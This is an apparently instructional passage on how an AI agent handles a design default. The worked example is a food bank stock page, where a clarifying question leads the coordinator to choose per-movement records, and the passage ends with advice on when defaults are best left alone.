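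### One decision from request to record

Suppose a food bank asks an agent for a web page where volunteers can see and update how much of each item is in stock. The agent plans a table with one row per item and a column for the quantity. If there are 40 tins of soup and a volunteer takes 12, the program replaces 40 with 28. The design is simple and would pass any test of the current stock.

The food bank has told the agent to ask up to three questions before building. One is whether anyone will need to know the stock on an earlier date, or which delivery an item came from. The coordinator says they will need both, because a funder wants monthly figures and manufacturers sometimes recall a batch. The planned table can't show either, because each update erases the previous quantity.

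The agent then compares three options:

| Option | Best if |
|---|---|
| One quantity per item, replaced at each update | Only the current stock matters |
| A copy of the stock list saved every month | The funder needs monthly figures, but nobody needs to trace a batch |
| A separate row for each delivery and withdrawal, with its date and batch | People need past stock levels and must be able to trace batches |

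The coordinator chooses to store each movement in a separate row, so the program now stores +40 and −12 and adds them to get 28. Even 200 movements a day would produce only 73,000 rows a year, which an ordinary database can add up quickly without a cache. To check the result, a volunteer enters a delivery and a withdrawal, then asks for the stock on the day before the withdrawal and for everything from that batch.

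The record takes less than a minute to read:

> We store every delivery and withdrawal as a separate row with its date and batch, because the funder needs monthly stock figures and we must trace recalled items. We rejected a single quantity per item because it loses this history, and monthly copies because we couldn't trace a batch from them. We should revisit this if stock pages take more than a second to load.

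If the food bank had a 20% chance of needing the history, and reconstructing it from paper would have taken 30 hours, the expected loss was 6 hours, compared with the few minutes the question took. The agent also chose PostgreSQL, which the food bank accepted without further discussion because its web host already provides and maintains it.

### When to leave the default alone

Most defaults don't need this treatment. If a choice is easy to reverse and any failure would be obvious, the team can wait for a problem to appear. If the existing code already settles the choice, following it is usually better than reconsidering it for each task. A familiar tool is a good choice when several options meet the requirements.

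A prototype that the team will discard within a week rarely justifies a debate about databases, but it still needs a check for silent fallbacks if people will use its results to decide whether the idea works.

Even a default known to be a poor fit may be worth keeping. If an unnecessary database needs 10 minutes of maintenance a month and replacing it would take 15 hours, recovering those hours would take seven and a half years.
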